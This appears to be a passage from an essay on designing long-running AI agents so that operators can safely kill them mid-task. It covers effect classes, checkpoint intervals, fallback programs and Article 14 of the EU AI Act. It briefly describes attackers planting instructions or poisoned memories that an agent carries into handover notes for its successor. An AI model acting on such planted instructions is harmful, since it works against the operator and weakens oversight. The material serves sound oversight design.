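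Promises made during long tasks can also go out of date. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes agents that resume a commitment after its conditions have changed. Suppose the shop agent promises a customer a replacement bowl on Monday, and the owner refunds the customer on Tuesday. If a new agent reads Monday's ledger entry on Wednesday, it may send the bowl as well. The entry accurately records the promise, but the agent should no longer act on it. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 offered any way to roll back. Many of the others study how agents remember things and had no need for one, so the count reflects what researchers have worked on, not how deployed agents behave.

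### Three classes of effect

No single mechanism covers a whole task of this kind, so the operator has to decide which protection each effect needs. One way is to sort effects by what a kill requires:

- Discardable effects exist only in places the operator controls, such as a staged folder. Recovery can delete them and nobody outside will notice.
- Compensable effects have reached someone else, but a later action can offset them well enough. Recovery has to find them and then either finish the work or offset it.
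- Final effects have reached the world, and nothing offsets them adequately. Recovery can only establish whether they happened.

Gray divided actions in a similar way. Some, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. The system must be able to undo or repeat others, such as database updates. A third group, which he called real actions, can't be undone, so the system should perform them only at commit.

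Researchers classify the same action differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), which describes an agent runtime with human checks, classes it as irreversible because the runtime can't restore the earlier state on its own. Mohammadi and colleagues also treat emails as irreversible. A correction can fix an email that gave the wrong opening hours, but not one that revealed a customer's home address. The class therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the tool.

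Whether an action can be undone can also change with time. An order for 200 printed boxes is discardable while it is a draft, compensable until the supplier starts printing, and final after that. A ledger entry for such an order should include the cancellation deadline, because a new agent that starts after it can no longer cancel the order.

Shell commands are hard to classify, because the harness may not be able to detect that a command is final until it has run. If a command can reach outside services, the operator has to treat it as potentially final.

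| Task | Discardable | Compensable | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week of software work | Edits, builds and test data in a container | A new version on the live servers, a rented test machine | Deletion of live data that has no backup, a published password |
| Running a small shop | Draft product pages, unsent replies | Orders before the supplier's deadline, price changes | Parcels that have left, a disclosed address |

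Most of the software work is discardable until the new version goes live, so the environment can provide most of the guarantee. In the shop, nearly everything that matters is compensable or final, so staging protects little of it. But the shop has only a few kinds of important action, such as ordering and refunding, and they repeat every day, so wrapped tools suit them well. An operator may reasonably favour the environment for one open-ended task and the tools for another.

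Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model won't remove the extra work of compensation. Once an agent has taken a step that conflicts with what the user now wants, even a perfect planner has to offset it, and if the step was final, no planner can fully satisfy the new request. The extra work decreases only if someone changes the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function, or postpones the step. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so it doesn't show how much extra work compensation takes in practice.

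They also define a reversibility ratio for each task:

ρ = tools whose effects are harmless or exactly reversible / all tools available for the task

They infer from this that a run of n actions will include at least (1 − ρ)n costly ones on average. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. A shop agent with eight harmless tools and two costly ones has ρ = 0.8, but if it issues refunds all day, far more than a fifth of its actions are costly. The ratio also counts a shell as one tool, whatever the shell can do. An operator would get a better estimate by counting the effects in a log.

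### How often to commit

The coding agent's operator has to decide how much work to stage before reviewing and committing it. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young gave a formula that answers the same question for long computing jobs that periodically save their progress. Engineers have used it ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

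Let c be the time one commit takes, M the average time between kills, and T the working time between commits. Commits then add c/T to each hour of work. A kill lands on average halfway through an interval and destroys about T/2 of work. Kills come once every M hours, so they cost about T/(2M) per hour. The total is

lost share ≈ c/T + T/(2M)

A short interval makes the first term large, and a long one makes the second term large. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives Young's formula:

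T = √(2cM)

Young's example was an IBM 360/50 computer that took 15 seconds to save its progress and failed every 14.72 hours on average. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

For the coding agent, suppose a review takes 10 minutes and a kill occurs every 50 working hours on average. The formula gives √(2 × 1/6 × 50), or about 4.1 hours.

| Interval | Time spent on reviews | Work lost to kills | Total |
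|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16.7% | 1.0% | 17.7% |
| 2 hours | 8.3% | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| 4.1 hours | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| 8 hours | 2.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| 16 hours | 1.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

Any checkpoint interval between two and eight hours adds little more overhead than the best one, so the operator can wait for a sensible stopping point, which agents rarely reach on schedule. *Checkpointing à la Young/Daly* notes that the formula was designed for supercomputer jobs that the system can interrupt. If an agent is interrupted halfway through replacing a library, a reviewer can't do much with the resulting program. Young already described his interval as a design goal for jobs that can save only at the end of steps of uneven length.

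Several features of agent work change the result:

- A new agent needs time to get started. Daly's refinement, as summarised in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015), replaces M with M plus the restart time. Even a two-hour restart lengthens the interval by only about five minutes. The approximation gets worse when kills come almost as often as commits.
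- If the agent keeps working during the review and loses only two minutes, the formula gives an interval of about 1 hour 50 minutes. But the reviewer still spends 10 minutes each time, so the reviewer's time may become the real limit.
- Recovery may save some of the uncommitted work. Zhai and colleagues tested a method that goes back only to the first costly action that conflicts with a changed request. It wasted 14.6 times fewer steps than starting again, with similar quality, on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps. If recovery saves half the work on average, the interval rises to about 5.8 hours.
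- Staged work drifts from the real files. The agent and its colleagues both change more as time passes, so the number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the interval. If a four-hour stage needs 12 minutes of merging on that basis, the best interval falls to about 2.7 hours.

Young also assumed that failures come at random, although he remarked that they tend to cluster because people wrongly think they have fixed the cause. An operator who has just killed an agent for bad behaviour should therefore expect another kill sooner than average. If the average time between kills falls to five hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 1 hour 20 minutes.

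The formula minimises lost time, on the assumption that a kill only discards uncommitted work. It gives the same answer whether the agent was drafting product descriptions or paying suppliers. The shop's owner can therefore use it to schedule reviews of discardable work, but not to decide how long a customer should wait for a refund or to estimate how much harm a half-finished batch of orders would do.

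### When stopping does the harm

Suppose the owner kills the shop agent on a Friday evening. No tool call is in progress and the ledger has no open entries, but the website keeps taking orders and the ads keep costing money. By Monday, forty customers have paid for parcels that nobody has packed. The state the agent left was acceptable for an hour or two but not for a weekend, so a definition of kill-safe for a running service needs a time limit.

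Candea and Fox could largely ignore this problem because their components restarted quickly, in under a second in their prototype. Other components had to tolerate only a short absence, and those waiting for an answer received an estimate of when to try again. An operator who kills an agent for misbehaving does not want it to restart quickly, and the service may be without its agent for days.

Researchers who study side effects face a related question about what an agent's default should be. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Doing nothing is a natural baseline for a robot in a quiet room, but a car that does nothing on a bend will leave the road. A safe default for the car is to slow down and pull over, and somebody has to choose that default for that particular job.

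For the shop, a safe default might be to pause the advertising, show customers a notice about delays and pass open conversations to the owner. The agent can't take these steps after a hard kill, so a small conventional program has to take them when the agent's signal stops. The program needs its own credentials, which allow only these actions, and regular tests in which the owner actually kills the agent. False alarms will sometimes close the shop for an hour when nothing is wrong.

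Closing is a reasonable default for a ceramics shop. If the shop supplied parts for medical equipment, closing might do more harm than leaving a faulty agent running for another hour, and the owner would need someone who could take over at once. Keeping someone ready is expensive, partly because they have to keep practising a job that the agent normally does.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, from the EU's AI Act, requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". High-risk areas include critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. The rule would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably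 not the coding agent or the ceramics shop.

The rule doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The 2027 date replaced 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. It concerns stops by a person, so it doesn't directly cover a power failure. A stop procedure that first finishes the current operation could satisfy it, so the article requires less than kill-safety. The provider may build the safeguard into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, so the guarantee can come from the tools, the environment or both. But the system must end up in a safe state, and evidence that each tool call is crash-safe would not establish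 that by itself.

### How much the agent can do itself

An agent can limit the damage from being killed mid-task by doing reversible steps first and leaving notes for its successor. Suppose a four-hour stage includes ten supplier orders. If the agent places them one by one as it works, a kill at a random moment will usually leave some placed and others not. If it places them all in the final minute, the chance that the kill interrupts them is only 1 in 240. These habits take little effort, and they help even with effects that nobody has built a tool for.

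Handover notes are an old technique too. Gray reported that programmers kept a "scratchpad" for long transactions, a database record that the program read whenever it became active again, either to continue the work or as a list of things to undo. An agent's notes can also record what a ledger usually lacks, such as why the agent rejected a supplier or what it intended to do next.

An agent's notes can mislead even when it doesn't intend them to. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary may omit the exact date or identifier needed for a later action and still look complete. They also cite TriggerBench, which tests whether agents act on a stored constraint without a reminder. Performance fell severely as the context grew. An agent told on Monday to leave final steps until last may therefore fail to do so on Thursday. Candea and Fox saw a similar trade-off in ordinary software, where a progress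 counter inside a component can describe the work more accurately than one outside it but is less trustworthy.

The case against relying on the agent is much stronger when the operator kills it out of distrust, because the agent wrote its notes with the same judgement that led to the bad behaviour. If an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent read, the agent may copy them into its notes and pass them to its successor. Ding and colleagues describe poisoned memories that take effect long after the attacker's session ends. After such a kill, the operator should reconstruct events from the ledger, the gate's records and the outside services, and keep the notes only as evidence.

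People who want the agent to share responsibility for crash safety can reply that most kills are routine, caused by time limits, crashes and full memory. If so, the agent's good habits help in most cases. An operator can expect them to reduce the average damage from a kill, but should not rely on them when estimating the worst case. A harness can also enforce the most valuable habit by holding final effects until the end of each stage, whatever order the agent chose.

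### Four ways to run the task anyway

An operator can narrow the task. The shop agent might answer questions and draft orders, which the owner then places. If the remaining actions are few enough, they can all go through wrapped tools, and the agent's code needs no direct authority. But the owner then does much of the work the agent was supposed to do, and the agent can't respond to anything the owner didn't foresee.

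A second option is to divide the task into stages and commit each one. At four hours per stage, a 40-hour week has ten stages and takes 100 minutes of reviewing. Some work, such as replacing a database library, doesn't divide well and may leave the application broken for two days. Gray's save points help here because they let a transaction return to its last save point after a restart without having made anything final. The coding agent can save a private snapshot every few minutes and offer the work for review only when the application runs again. The snapshots limit lost work, but the agent's changes still diverge from the colleagues' code until then.

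The operator can also require a person to approve final effects. If the shop sends 60 refunds and orders a day and each takes a minute to check, the owner spends an hour a day on approvals and will probably start approving them without reading them. Requiring approval only above a set amount can cut the number to five, but a faulty agent could then issue hundreds of small refunds, so the payment tool needs a daily limit as well. The person also needs to know what recovery would involve before approving anything. Kang and colleagues point out that with designs such as SagaLLM and STRATUS, people can audit a rollback only after it has run.

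Finally, the operator can accept some risk, provided someone states how likely the bad outcome is and how much harm it would do. For example, the ten supplier orders go out in the last minute of each four-hour stage. If a random kill happens every 50 hours on average, one kill in 240 will land among the orders, or about one every 12,000 working hours. At worst, the owner has to phone suppliers about ten orders. Many owners would accept that rather than pay for a better ordering system. But the estimate depends on a complete list of final effects. If the agent also has a shell with general network access and the shop's passwords, nobody can complete that list, and the operator can't state the risk until the environment or narrower credentials limit what the shell can reach.

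Most operators will combine these options. The coding agent can work in a container without access to live systems, submit its work for review about twice a day, and leave releases to a person. The shop needs wrapped tools for money and stock, spending limits, and a fallback program that runs when the agent stops. If nobody is available at weekends, the owner might also stop the agent every Friday afternoon, after it has finished the day's orders.
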